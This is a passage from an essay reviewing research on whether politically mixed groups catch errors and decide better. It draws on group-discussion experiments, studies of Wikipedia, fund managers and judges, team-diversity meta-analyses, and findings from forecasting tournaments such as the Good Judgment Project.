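Discussion often fails to solve the problem because it favours facts that everyone already knows. If each panellist has a 20% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% for a fact known to only one. Each panellist starts out unaware of four of A's strengths and will hear 0.8 of them on average. That raises A's average count to 2.8, still below B's three. The panel will often choose B, and its members will feel more confident because everyone agreed.

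This panel fails because its members know the same things about B and began with the same preference, even though none of them has a political bias or is suppressing dissent. A shared ideology could make both conditions more likely, for example if everyone reads the same newspapers and journals. But shared training could do the same, and people with different politics may still know the same facts.

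In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups solve hidden-profile tasks. They gave 135 groups of three one such task, with four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when every member favoured a wrong candidate. These groups discussed the case more intensively and were less biased towards information that everyone already had. Groups did better still if one member favoured the right candidate at the start.

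A dissenter can thus help a group even when wrong. When forecasts are averaged, a mistaken dissenter improves the result only if the error offsets other members' errors. In a discussion, a mistaken dissenter can also prompt colleagues to explain their reasons, which may bring out a fact that only one of them knew. However, the disagreement in this experiment was about the candidates, which makes it viewpoint diversity. A politically mixed panel gets the same benefit only if its members' politics lead them to different opinions on the question they have to decide.

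### Authentic dissent and devil's advocates

Experiments suggest that authentic dissent, which comes from someone who actually holds the minority view, works better than asking a group member to argue the other side. If disagreement is what helps, though, a like-minded group might still get it from such a devil's advocate, who would be much easier to find than an expert with opposing politics.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared like-minded and mixed groups using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option in a business decision, and in others, one member favoured a different option. The researchers also told some groups to use a devil's advocate. Each group could request more information before deciding. Like-minded groups tended to ask for material that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement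 reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident that they were right.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues found a similar difference in the quality of people's ideas. In a 2001 experiment, groups faced either an authentic dissenter or a devil's advocate, and the researchers varied what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with an authentic dissenter came up with more original solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, people who heard a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the view they already held, although the technique is meant to make them question it.

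One plausible reason is that a group can discount an assigned objection. Members know the advocate will stop when the exercise ends, so they don't need to win the advocate over, whereas an authentic dissenter keeps objecting until somebody answers. Authentic dissenters also tend to know the best arguments for their position because they have relied on them before. An advocate who shares the group's politics may attack the points the group already considers weak and leave its common assumptions unchallenged.

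Devil's advocates may still be useful. The experiments compare them with authentic dissenters, and a like-minded panel may not have any. An advocate with expert knowledge and time to prepare might also do better than a volunteer in a laboratory. The experiments measured original ideas and balanced reading, which should help people catch errors, but they didn't measure error detection directly.

### Preparing for opponents and taking their advice

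Political difference can also change how people behave before a discussion starts. Denise Lewin Loyd and colleagues (2013) asked 186 Democrats and Republicans to read a murder mystery and decide who was guilty. They then told each participant to prepare to meet a partner who had reached a different conclusion. They told some participants that the partner belonged to their own party, and others that the partner belonged to the other party. Both Democrats and Republicans prepared more thoroughly when they expected to meet someone from the other party.

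The mystery had nothing to do with politics, and the partner disagreed in both conditions, so only the partner's party could explain the difference. Loyd and colleagues think that people who expect to meet someone similar concentrate on getting along and think less about the problem. If so, a mixed group could scrutinise even apolitical work better than a like-minded one. But the participants were preparing to meet a stranger, while colleagues who have worked together for years may care about getting along whatever their politics, and may already know what the others will say. Better preparation also helps only if people listen to each other in the meeting.

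There is evidence that people listen selectively. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked people whether coloured shapes were "blaps", an invented category. Participants first saw how four advisers classified the shapes and whether the advisers agreed with them on political statements. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the statements and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one adviser classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance. Participants believed the advisers were other people, but computer programs generated the advisers' answers.

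Participants then classified new shapes. On each trial, they could consult one of two advisers, and they expected a bonus for good performance. The table gives each adviser's average competence rating, from 0 to 100, and how often participants chose that adviser. Participants with no preference would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time.

| Adviser's politics | Accuracy on shapes | Competence rating | Share of choices |
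|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 80% | 75 | 33% |
| Similar | 50% | 69 | 30% |
| Different | 80% | 63 | 24% |
| Different | 50% | 56 | 13% |

People more often chose the political ally who was guessing than the opponent who was usually right. Political similarity raised an adviser's competence rating by about 12 points on average, while accuracy raised it by about six. Marks and colleagues got the same results with a second sample.

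Participants who always consulted the more accurate of the two advisers on offer would have received correct advice 75% of the time, compared with 65% if they had chosen at random. Their actual choices gave them correct advice an estimated 67% of the time, so they gained little from having seen which advisers were accurate. Some of the shortfall may be due to the difficulty of keeping track of four advisers rather than to politics.

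In mixed groups, this works against the benefit that Loyd and colleagues found. People prepare better when they expect to meet a political opponent, but they may then give too little weight to what the opponent says. In like-minded groups, members may trust a colleague's work on an unrelated technical matter too much because they agree about politics. A record of who has been right would help either kind of group only if people used it, and these participants were biased even though they had seen feedback on every answer.

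The bias may be smaller where politics is less conspicuous. Marks and colleagues mixed political statements in with the shapes, which kept each adviser's views visible. They also excluded 57 of the 154 people who started because they could not reliably say which advisers were similar to them. Many coworkers know less about each other's politics than the remaining participants knew about their advisers'.

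## Politically mixed teams at work

Political mixing could help colleagues more or less than it helps the volunteers in most group experiments, who are strangers to each other. Colleagues have to finish a job together, may bear grudges and often choose whom they work with. Studies of real teams capture these conditions, but researchers can rarely assign people to teams and usually have to infer their politics from records such as political donations.

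### Wikipedia's editors

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) studies more than 200,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. It concludes that politically mixed teams of editors write better articles, especially on political topics.

Shi and colleagues inferred the politics of Wikipedia's editors from how much text each had added to articles in Wikipedia's categories for American conservatism and American liberalism. Scores ran from −1, for someone who wrote a great deal and only on liberal topics, to +1 for the conservative equivalent. Anyone who wrote little on either got a score near 0. The researchers measured how politically mixed an article's team was by the variance of its editors' scores. The variance averaged 0.074, on a scale where a team of committed liberals would be near 0 and a team split evenly between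 the two extremes would be 1.

The method assumes that people write mostly about their own side, and the check on this assumption was weak. The researchers sent 500 editors a survey about their party, and 118 replied, more than half of them from outside the United States. After dropping independents, the researchers had 28 usable answers, including seven from people who had chosen "other" and were classified using their written comments. The correlation between party and edits was 0.35, but with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. A correlation of 0.35 means that someone using the edits to tell a Democrat from a Republican would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second survey, with 41 usable answers, found a correlation of only 0.25.

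The noise in this measure may not be random, so it could create an association rather than hide a real one, as noise usually does. An editor has to write a lot about politics to score far from 0, so a "mixed" team is also one with committed writers, who probably produce better articles whatever their politics. The problem is worst for political articles, because adding text to one also moves the editor's own score away from 0. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the editors' experience, article length, and the number of edits and editors, which should reduce the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

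The quality scores came from an algorithm, because human editors have not graded most articles. The algorithm sorts articles into six classes, from "stub" to "featured article". It assigns the same class as human graders 63% of the time and comes within one class 91% of the time.

The average team score rises from 0.042 for stubs to 0.102 for featured articles among political articles, but only from 0.060 to 0.090 among science articles. The contrast is sharper after the adjustments. In the study's 2017 preprint, Shi and colleagues report that a one-unit increase in the team score multiplies the odds of a higher quality class by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on social issues or science. When editors are scored another way, in the published supplement, the multipliers are larger but the topics rank in the same order.

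These multipliers exaggerate the practical difference, because one unit is the whole distance from a uniform team to one split between the extremes. For a more typical difference between two teams (one standard deviation, or 0.048), the odds rise by about 15% for political articles, 4% for social issues and 3% for science. We would expect this order if political variety helps mainly where politics affects what people notice and get wrong.

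This study measured article quality with an algorithm that uses only features of the text and does not check whether any statement is true. In Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, describes a good article as readable, comprehensive, well-sourced and linked to other material. An article with a dozen falsehoods could still score well if it were long, tidy and full of footnotes. Opponents who demand a source for every sentence may make an article more accurate, but this study did not measure accuracy.

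On the discussion pages, where editors argue about changes, the most mixed third of teams used a 23% more varied vocabulary than the least mixed third but covered a slightly narrower range of subjects. The most mixed teams also debated more, were a little less hostile and more often cited Wikipedia's policies, such as the requirement of a neutral point of view. In a model fitted by Shi and colleagues, the narrower focus accounts for 37% of the association between political mix and quality, and the citing of rules for only 6%. These shares are rough because the model fits the data rather poorly.

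Editors also choose their own articles and can leave. People who hate arguing with opponents presumably give up, and those who stay may be unusually patient. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that randomly assembled mixed teams might not do better. An article's subject can also affect both its quality and who edits it. For example, Wikipedia files the page on Ronald Reagan under conservatism, but so many people from both sides edited it that its recalculated political score was almost exactly neutral. If famous subjects attract better and more politically varied editors, their articles will be good and their teams mixed even if the mix doesn't improve the articles.

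### Pairs assigned at random

*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoided self-selection by assigning partners at random. The 432 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, wrote notes adding missing context to misleading political posts, as volunteers do on the social network X. The task resembles error detection because a good note must identify what the post leaves out. Participants first wrote a note alone, then agreed on a joint version with a partner in an online chat. A panel of experts rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10.

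Joint notes scored 3.4 on average and individual notes 2.9. Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. Comparing mixed pairs with same-party pairs avoids this problem, because both had a second attempt. On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved by 0.78 points and pairs of Republicans by 0.11. On posts from Democratic accounts, mixed pairs did no better than pairs of Democrats.

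The result for Republican posts is barely statistically significant. Pairs of Democrats and pairs of Republicans did about equally well on these posts, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that Republicans go easy on their own side and need a Democrat to object. If that were the reason, pairs of Democrats should also have beaten pairs of Republicans.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about political labels. Pairs who learned each other's party before they started improved their notes by only 0.16 points, compared with 0.76 for pairs who did not. Democratic and Republican members of the public who rated the notes saw a similar difference. Labels also reduced the improvement in like-minded pairs, so hostility between opponents cannot fully explain the effect. This result seems at odds with the laboratory finding that people prepare harder for a partner from the other party. Perhaps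 the label makes people work harder beforehand but makes the conversation worse, though no study has measured both in the same people.

### Fund managers

Investing is closer to forecasting than encyclopedia writing is, since fund managers bet on the future and their returns show how well they bet. Evans, Prado and colleagues (2020), in *Identity, Diversity, and Team Performance*, examined team-managed American mutual funds from 1992 to 2016. They inferred each manager's politics from donations to candidates and parties. A manager who gave only to Republicans scored +1, one who gave only to Democrats scored −1, and one who gave nothing scored 0. To measure a team's diversity, they took half the distance between each member's score and the average score of the other members, then averaged the results across the team. A team of one Republican donor and one Democratic donor has a diversity of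 1, a Republican donor and a non-donor 0.5, and two non-donors 0.

Only about a fifth of the managers had made political donations, so much of the measured diversity is between donors and non-donors. Evans and colleagues argue that not donating shows weak political commitment. This is a strong assumption, but their result does not depend on it, because the association between diversity and returns became stronger when they kept only teams with at least two donors.

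Funds with maximum diversity earned about 1.8 percentage points a year more than funds with none, after adjustment for risk. The paper's conclusion gives the advantage of mixed teams as 0.3 points. The two figures are roughly compatible because few teams are at either extreme. If returns rise in proportion to diversity, a more typical difference in diversity of 0.2 between two teams would be worth about 0.36 points a year. That is still valuable because few fund managers reliably beat the market.

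Mixed teams might do better only because better managers end up in them. Evans and colleagues could test this because many managers work in several teams at once. They found that the same manager, in the same month, did better in a fund where colleagues had different politics. This study comes closer than any other study of working teams to holding skill constant, but firms still decided which managers to put together, possibly for reasons that the data do not show.

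The study also found some evidence for both ways a shared ideology could do harm, by leaving shared biases uncorrected and by weakening scrutiny. Earlier research had shown that Democratic managers prefer companies with high environmental and social ratings, while Republican managers are more willing to hold companies with low ones. In mixed teams, Democrats held stocks with ratings about 7.5% lower than in like-minded teams, and Republicans held stocks with ratings about 7% higher. Both preferences were weaker in mixed teams, as one would expect if colleagues correct a shared bias. Promotions and demotions also depended more on results when a manager's politics differed from the team's. Evans and colleagues infer that political opponents monitor one another more closely, though they did not observe monitoring directly.

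Evans and colleagues measured how far apart the parties were in the legislature of the state where each firm had its headquarters. Diversity was associated with higher returns in states and years with below-median polarisation, but the association was much weaker above the median. Polarisation generally grew over these years, so some of this difference may have another cause, such as a change in the industry. The abstract of the version in *Management Science* repeats the main conclusions of *Identity, Diversity, and Team Performance*, including the finding about polarisation.

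### Judges

US federal appeals courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so judges can't choose like-minded colleagues. In 1998 the legal scholars Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied cases in which established doctrine conflicted with the outcome the panel's majority would prefer politically. Panels followed the doctrine more often when one judge was appointed by a president of the other party. They compared this judge to a whistleblower, because the judge can expose a departure from the law by writing a dissent.

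Cass Sunstein and colleagues later found that judges' votes shift towards the politics of the colleagues they sit with. A Republican appointee votes more conservatively beside two other Republican appointees than beside two Democratic ones. They did not find this effect in cases about abortion or the death penalty, perhaps because judges already hold firm views on these.

A judge who ignores established doctrine to reach a welcome result has made an error, even if the doctrine is mistaken, and colleagues with the same politics might let it pass. Evidence on whether judges follow doctrine is a stronger test of whether colleagues catch errors than evidence that demographic variety makes rulings by like-minded judges less ideological.

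### Team diversity in general

Advocates of mixed teams often cite the much larger literature on diversity at work. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis (a statistical average of many studies) of 2,638 results from 615 published and unpublished reports. It separates demographic diversity (such as sex and age), job-related diversity (such as role and length of service) and cognitive diversity. The cognitive category consists mostly of differences in education and also includes personality and values, so it is a poor guide to whether people solve problems differently.

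The table compares their average correlations with those from a 2012 meta-analysis of 146 studies by van Dijk and colleagues, who called the third kind "deep-level" diversity. The last column converts the 2024 figures into the chance that a team with above-average diversity also performs above average, assuming diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. If diversity made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

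| Kind of diversity | Correlation, 2012 | Correlation, 2024 | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | −0.02 | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Job-related | 0.05 | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| Cognitive or deep-level | −0.01 | 0.020 | 50.6% |

On average, then, a team's diversity barely predicts its performance, but results vary widely between studies. For all three kinds of diversity together, the middle 80% of true correlations should lie between about −0.17 and 0.22. This corresponds to a 45% to 57% chance that the more diverse of two teams performs better.

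Some of this variation depends on the task. Job-related and cognitive diversity helped more when the work was complex. Diversity was also more strongly correlated with performance in research and development teams (0.058, compared with 0.020 elsewhere) and where the goal was creativity or innovation. The correlation was weaker in countries where people defer more to authority, perhaps because junior members there keep quiet. How long a team had worked together and how closely its members depended on each other made little difference. Even in the most favourable of these settings, the average correlation was below 0.1.

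Wallrich and colleagues had no category for political diversity, because studies of team diversity rarely measure it. Their closest category was diversity of values, which had no reliable link with performance. This is weak evidence against politically mixed teams, because people in the same party can differ in their values and most studies of values at work are not about politics. The general literature doesn't prove that politically mixed teams do better either, because it consists of studies of differences such as age, education and job titles.

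The literature may itself be politically slanted. Wallrich and colleagues cite Duarte and colleagues' argument that progressive researchers might be keen to find benefits of diversity. Links between diversity and performance were stronger in articles that set out to test them than in articles that reported them in passing, which ordinary publication bias could explain. Statistically significant results showing harm from demographic diversity appeared only about a third as often as the model predicted, though the estimate is imprecise (13% to 73%). Reluctance among researchers or journals to publish unwelcome results would produce such a shortfall.

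### Conflict and the rules that contain it

Averages near zero could mean that diversity does nothing, or that its benefits and harms cancel out. There is some evidence of harms. A 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, which Wallrich and colleagues summarise, found that teams with more varied personalities, values and cultures had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together less well (−0.13), but performed about as well as other teams. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined data from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity makes people more likely to divide their colleagues into "us" and "them".

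Conflict can also make people leave. Evans and colleagues cite research that found higher turnover in mixed teams. In their own data, the fund managers who had the longest careers and managed the most money tended to work in politically uniform teams. These managers probably had the most say over whom they worked with, which suggests that people who can avoid political opponents at work often do. A firm that wants mixed teams may therefore have to require them.

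Disagreement is tiring even when it improves the work. Wikipedia editors who answered the survey complained about having to convince stubborn opponents of things they considered obvious. One described an intense fight over an article related to homosexuality but admitted that it had improved the article. The worst conflicts arose when a lone editor tried to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled, and they often ended with someone getting banned. In theory, one dissenter can provide most of the benefit of a mixed group when the task is to spot errors, but only if that person stays in the group long enough to be heard.

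James Evans, a sociologist who worked on the Wikipedia study, says in University of Chicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that Wikipedia works because people can appeal to its guidelines, and that a community without such rules could become toxic. Citing rules accounts for a small share of the association in the statistical model, but this does not refute his view. All the teams worked under the same rules, so the study could not show what would have happened without them.

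Croatian Wikipedia shows what can happen when rules fail. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) describe how a small group of administrators took over the site and controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020. The group introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. For several years, the article on Jasenovac, where Croatia's fascist wartime regime ran a concentration and extermination camp, called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'.

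The Serbian edition was roughly the same size and age and faced similar threats, yet it largely escaped. From interviews with members of both communities, Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the Croatian edition was a more tempting target, had in its early years been less open about who could gain power, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. Two cases are not enough to establish which of these mattered most. Croatian Wikipedia did have dissenters, but they could not correct the errors because their opponents had the power to remove dissenters.

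Political mixing seems to have helped when the two sides had different knowledge or blind spots and shared a standard for settling disputes. Wikipedia's editors can demand a reliable source, judges can point to a doctrine, and fund managers find out what their stocks earned. Politics also did less harm when it was less prominent, as with fund managers in calmer states and pairs who didn't know each other's party. Social scientists who disagree about how to measure racism have a harder task, because the standard is part of their dispute. An adversarial collaboration could help them agree on one.

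## What forecasting tournaments show about ideology and teams

In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2007) described watching political advisers explain away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side seemed to learn anything when events proved it wrong. Forecasting tournaments make failed predictions harder to explain away, because people give numerical probabilities for events that will clearly happen or not, and the organisers score them.

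### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 experts who made 82,361 predictions over about 20 years. They included professors, journalists, Marxists and free-marketeers. According to a post about the book on Jason Collins's blog, the experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. A question usually had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

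Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't.

Tetlock then compared the experts with simple rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the results on a composite scale where the average expert scores 0 and higher is better. Random guessing scored −0.01. A rule that cautiously projected each country's recent trend scored 0.035, and statistical models that used past values of several variables scored 0.07. These models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while even the best experts struggled to explain more than 20%.

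Tetlock rejects the claim, common in popular accounts, that the experts did no better than chimps throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues write that the study did not show this, though the experts had trouble beating specialists from other fields and simple extrapolation. The experts also clearly beat undergraduates.

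### Ideology and style of thinking

Experts' accuracy had no significant relationship with whether they leaned left or right, or with their education, years of experience or access to classified information. Famous experts were slightly less accurate than obscure ones.

The best predictor of accuracy was how experts thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" use many ideas, hold them tentatively and are quick to see the other side's case. On the scale where the average expert scores 0, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which is worse than random guessing. The gap of 0.04 is half the distance between random guessing and the best statistical models.

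Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how far experts should have shifted their views after each outcome. According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, when their forecasts were wrong, foxes made 59% of that shift and hedgehogs made 19%. When their forecasts were right, foxes made 60% of it and hedgehogs made 80%.

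This difference accumulates over successive forecasts. If an expert gets one forecast right and the next one wrong, and each result should shift the expert's confidence in a favourite theory by 20 percentage points, the two shifts should cancel. A fox's confidence rises 12 points and then falls 12, but a hedgehog's rises 16 and falls 4, leaving the hedgehog 12 points more confident than before.

Moderates forecast somewhat better than extremists overall, but the gap was large only among hedgehogs. Among foxes, extremism made little difference or, in LeCompte's account, helped slightly. Hedgehogs also did worse in their own specialities than outside them. Perhaps knowing more about a subject gives a committed person more ways to defend a favourite theory, which would fit Kunda's point that motivated reasoning needs a plausible justification.

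Given these results, inviting a prominent champion of each side is a risky way to balance a panel. Such people may well be extreme hedgehogs, and their forecasts would probably be poor even if their political biases offset each other.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Tetlock's finding about left and right concerns individuals, so the political make-up of a group could still matter. People on the left and right can be equally accurate on average while making opposite mistakes.

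A left-wing forecaster might give the left an 80% chance in each of two elections, while a right-wing forecaster gives the right an 80% chance in each. If each side wins one election, both forecasters are nearly right once and badly wrong once, and both get a Brier score of 0.34. Researchers who scored only individuals would conclude that ideology made no difference. But the average of the two forecasts is 50% each time, which scores 0.25, while averaging the forecasts of two such left-wing forecasters would still score 0.34.

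The same finding would appear if left and right made identical mistakes, because each side's average accuracy does not show how forecasters' errors correlate with those of their allies and opponents.

### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a series of forecasting tournaments. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy by the end of 2011. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others ran one group, the Good Judgment Project. It did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017).

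The project was also a set of experiments. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, with 199 questions. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned participants to training or no training, and also to one of four ways of forecasting: alone, alone but seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Teams had up to 25 members, who discussed the questions on a website.

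In the second year, the researchers took the top 2% of first-year forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The table gives that year's average Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are halved to match the scale used here.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
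| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone improved the score by 8% and teamwork alone by 18%. Trained teams did 28% better than untrained individuals, and superforecasters did 51% better. Training and teamwork also reduced overconfidence. Moore and colleagues found that, over three years of the tournament, forecasters were overconfident by 3 percentage points overall, but by only 1 point if they were trained and worked in teams.

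The table reports individual scores, so some of the benefit of teamwork may come from members moving towards their team's average, as in the experiment on partisan crowds. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the first year, people who saw the spread of others' forecasts could also move towards the average, and they did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts but worse than people in teams. Sharing news articles and arguing about reasons apparently helped too.

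The superforecasters' lead has several possible causes. Mellers and colleagues chose them for skill, so there is no randomly chosen control group. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck is not a good explanation, because lucky people should fall back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the top performers did not fall back in either of two successive years.

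Even good teams can be wrong together. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without incident. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66. The teams' reasoning may still have been sound, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

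### Actively open-minded thinking

Foxes resemble people who score high on what the psychologist Jonathan Baron, a member of the project, calls actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for reasons one might be wrong and weighing them fairly. The project measured it with a short questionnaire. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. Agreeing that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness lowered their score.

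*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined 743 of the forecasters. The more accurate forecasters were more open-minded, did better on tests of cognitive ability and knew more about politics.

This kind of questionnaire measures whether people approve of open-mindedness, which is not quite the same as practising it. Its items also use the word "beliefs", which religious respondents to Keith Stanovich's scale took to mean their faith, so it may underrate how open-minded religious forecasters are.

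Open-mindedness would reduce the harm from a shared ideology, because open-minded members will look for the objections a political opponent would have raised, though they can only look for the ones they can imagine.

### Bias, information and noise

A lower Brier score doesn't show why a forecaster improved. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a statistical model that divides forecasting error into three components, and applies it to the project's data.

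Their explanation uses the example of a forecaster who must give the probability that a fair coin, tossed twice, lands heads both times. With no other information, the right answer is 25%.

- If the forecaster sees the first toss, the right answer becomes 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecasts now vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is *information*.
- If the forecaster thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the forecast with nothing else to go on will be 36% instead of 25%. An error that pushes the average forecast up or down is *bias*.
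- If the forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the forecasts will again switch between 50% and 0%, but for no good reason. This useless variation is *noise*.

In the model, an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, Z, is above zero. Z follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The forecaster sees only some signals, misreads others, and forms an impression X of that sum. The three components are then

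bias = mean of X − mean of Z

information = covariance of X and Z

noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

An ideal forecaster would have no bias, no noise and an information score of 1.

Satopää and colleagues compared groups of forecasters 30 days before each question closed. The table shows the model's estimate of how much of the first group's Brier score each component would remove.

| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
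|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: untrained to trained | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained: individuals to teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained: individuals to teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams to superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Less noise always made the largest contribution. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to correct biases and the teams to pool information and avoid groupthink. Superforecasters seem to owe their success more to consistency than to unusual insight. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, with a probability of at least 99% in the model. The probability that superforecasters were less biased than trained teams was 73%. The project had warned its teams about groupthink and told them to question one another, so teams without those instructions might not do as well.

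Political bias may still matter substantially even though noise matters most. In this analysis, "bias" means overestimating or underestimating the chance of change from the status quo. A partisan who overestimates the chance of welcome changes and underestimates the chance of unwelcome ones by the same amount may have no bias on average. This wishful thinking would count as noise in the model, because it makes forecasts vary in a way unrelated to what happens.

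If everyone on a team shares the same hopes, this kind of noise becomes a shared error, and the members' forecasts become correlated. Satopää and colleagues include these correlations in their model and note that shared information or shared misconceptions can cause them. But the correlations were not their main interest, and they did not compare political allies with opponents.

### Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1

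The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts gave some forecasters more weight than others, favoured recent forecasts and then "extremised" the result, moving it away from 50%. Making the combined forecast bolder than the individual ones is correct if the forecasters have different pieces of evidence.

Suppose an event starts out at even odds. Three forecasters each find a separate clue that makes it 70% likely, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the clues are independent, Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds:

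(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) = 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of 93%. Each forecaster was right to say 70%, but their average, also 70%, is too cautious because nobody had all three clues. The average would have an expected Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a forecast of 93%.

Now suppose that all three forecasters read the same article. They have only one clue between them, and the right forecast is still 70%. Extremising to 93% would count the article three times and worsen the expected score from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50%. If the article was misleading and the real chance was 40%, extremising would worsen the expected score from 0.33 to 0.52.

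How far to extremise depends on how many separate clues the group has. In a simple model with even starting odds and bell-curve errors, the answer is to raise the odds to the power of the effective number of forecasters:

combined odds = (typical odds)^(n/(1 + (n − 1)r))

where n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between the errors in their clues. If ten people all say 70% and r is 0.1, the combined forecast should be 99%. If r is 0.5, it should be 82%, and if r is 1, it should stay at 70%.

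A like-minded group can therefore go wrong by misjudging how correlated its members' errors are. If ten allies wrongly believe they reached the same view almost independently, they will be nearly certain when they should be only fairly confident. For the same reason, agreement between political opponents is stronger evidence than agreement between allies, as long as the opponents' errors are less correlated. Teammates who discuss everything also come to share the same information, so their forecasts should need less extremising than those of strangers.

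Extremising also requires people to disagree because they have different information. If they have much the same information and differ only because of noise, a plain average is enough, as Tetlock and colleagues explain. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the crowd.

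### The politics of superforecasters

Little is known about how superforecasters vote. Participants in the project took political tests before joining, but the paper by Mellers and colleagues does not report their ideology. It does report that 83% were men, 76% were American and 64% had some postgraduate training, and that their average age was 36. Participants had to have a bachelor's degree, and many heard about the project through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. These figures describe everyone who entered, and superforecasters may differ from the rest.

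Some evidence suggests that tournament forecasters are politically moderate. Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of the project, summarises a 2019 study by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes. In a two-year tournament, people who forecast American domestic events had more moderate political attitudes than those who did not. They also attributed more moderate views to the other side. Forecasting may make people more moderate, but moderate people may also enjoy forecasting more.

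If superforecasters are mostly moderate foxes, their success doesn't show how a group of committed partisans would perform. It might show that political balance matters less in a group selected for accuracy and open-mindedness. But if superforecasters also lean the same way politically, as one might suspect of a highly educated group, they could share errors on the few questions where politics affects judgement.

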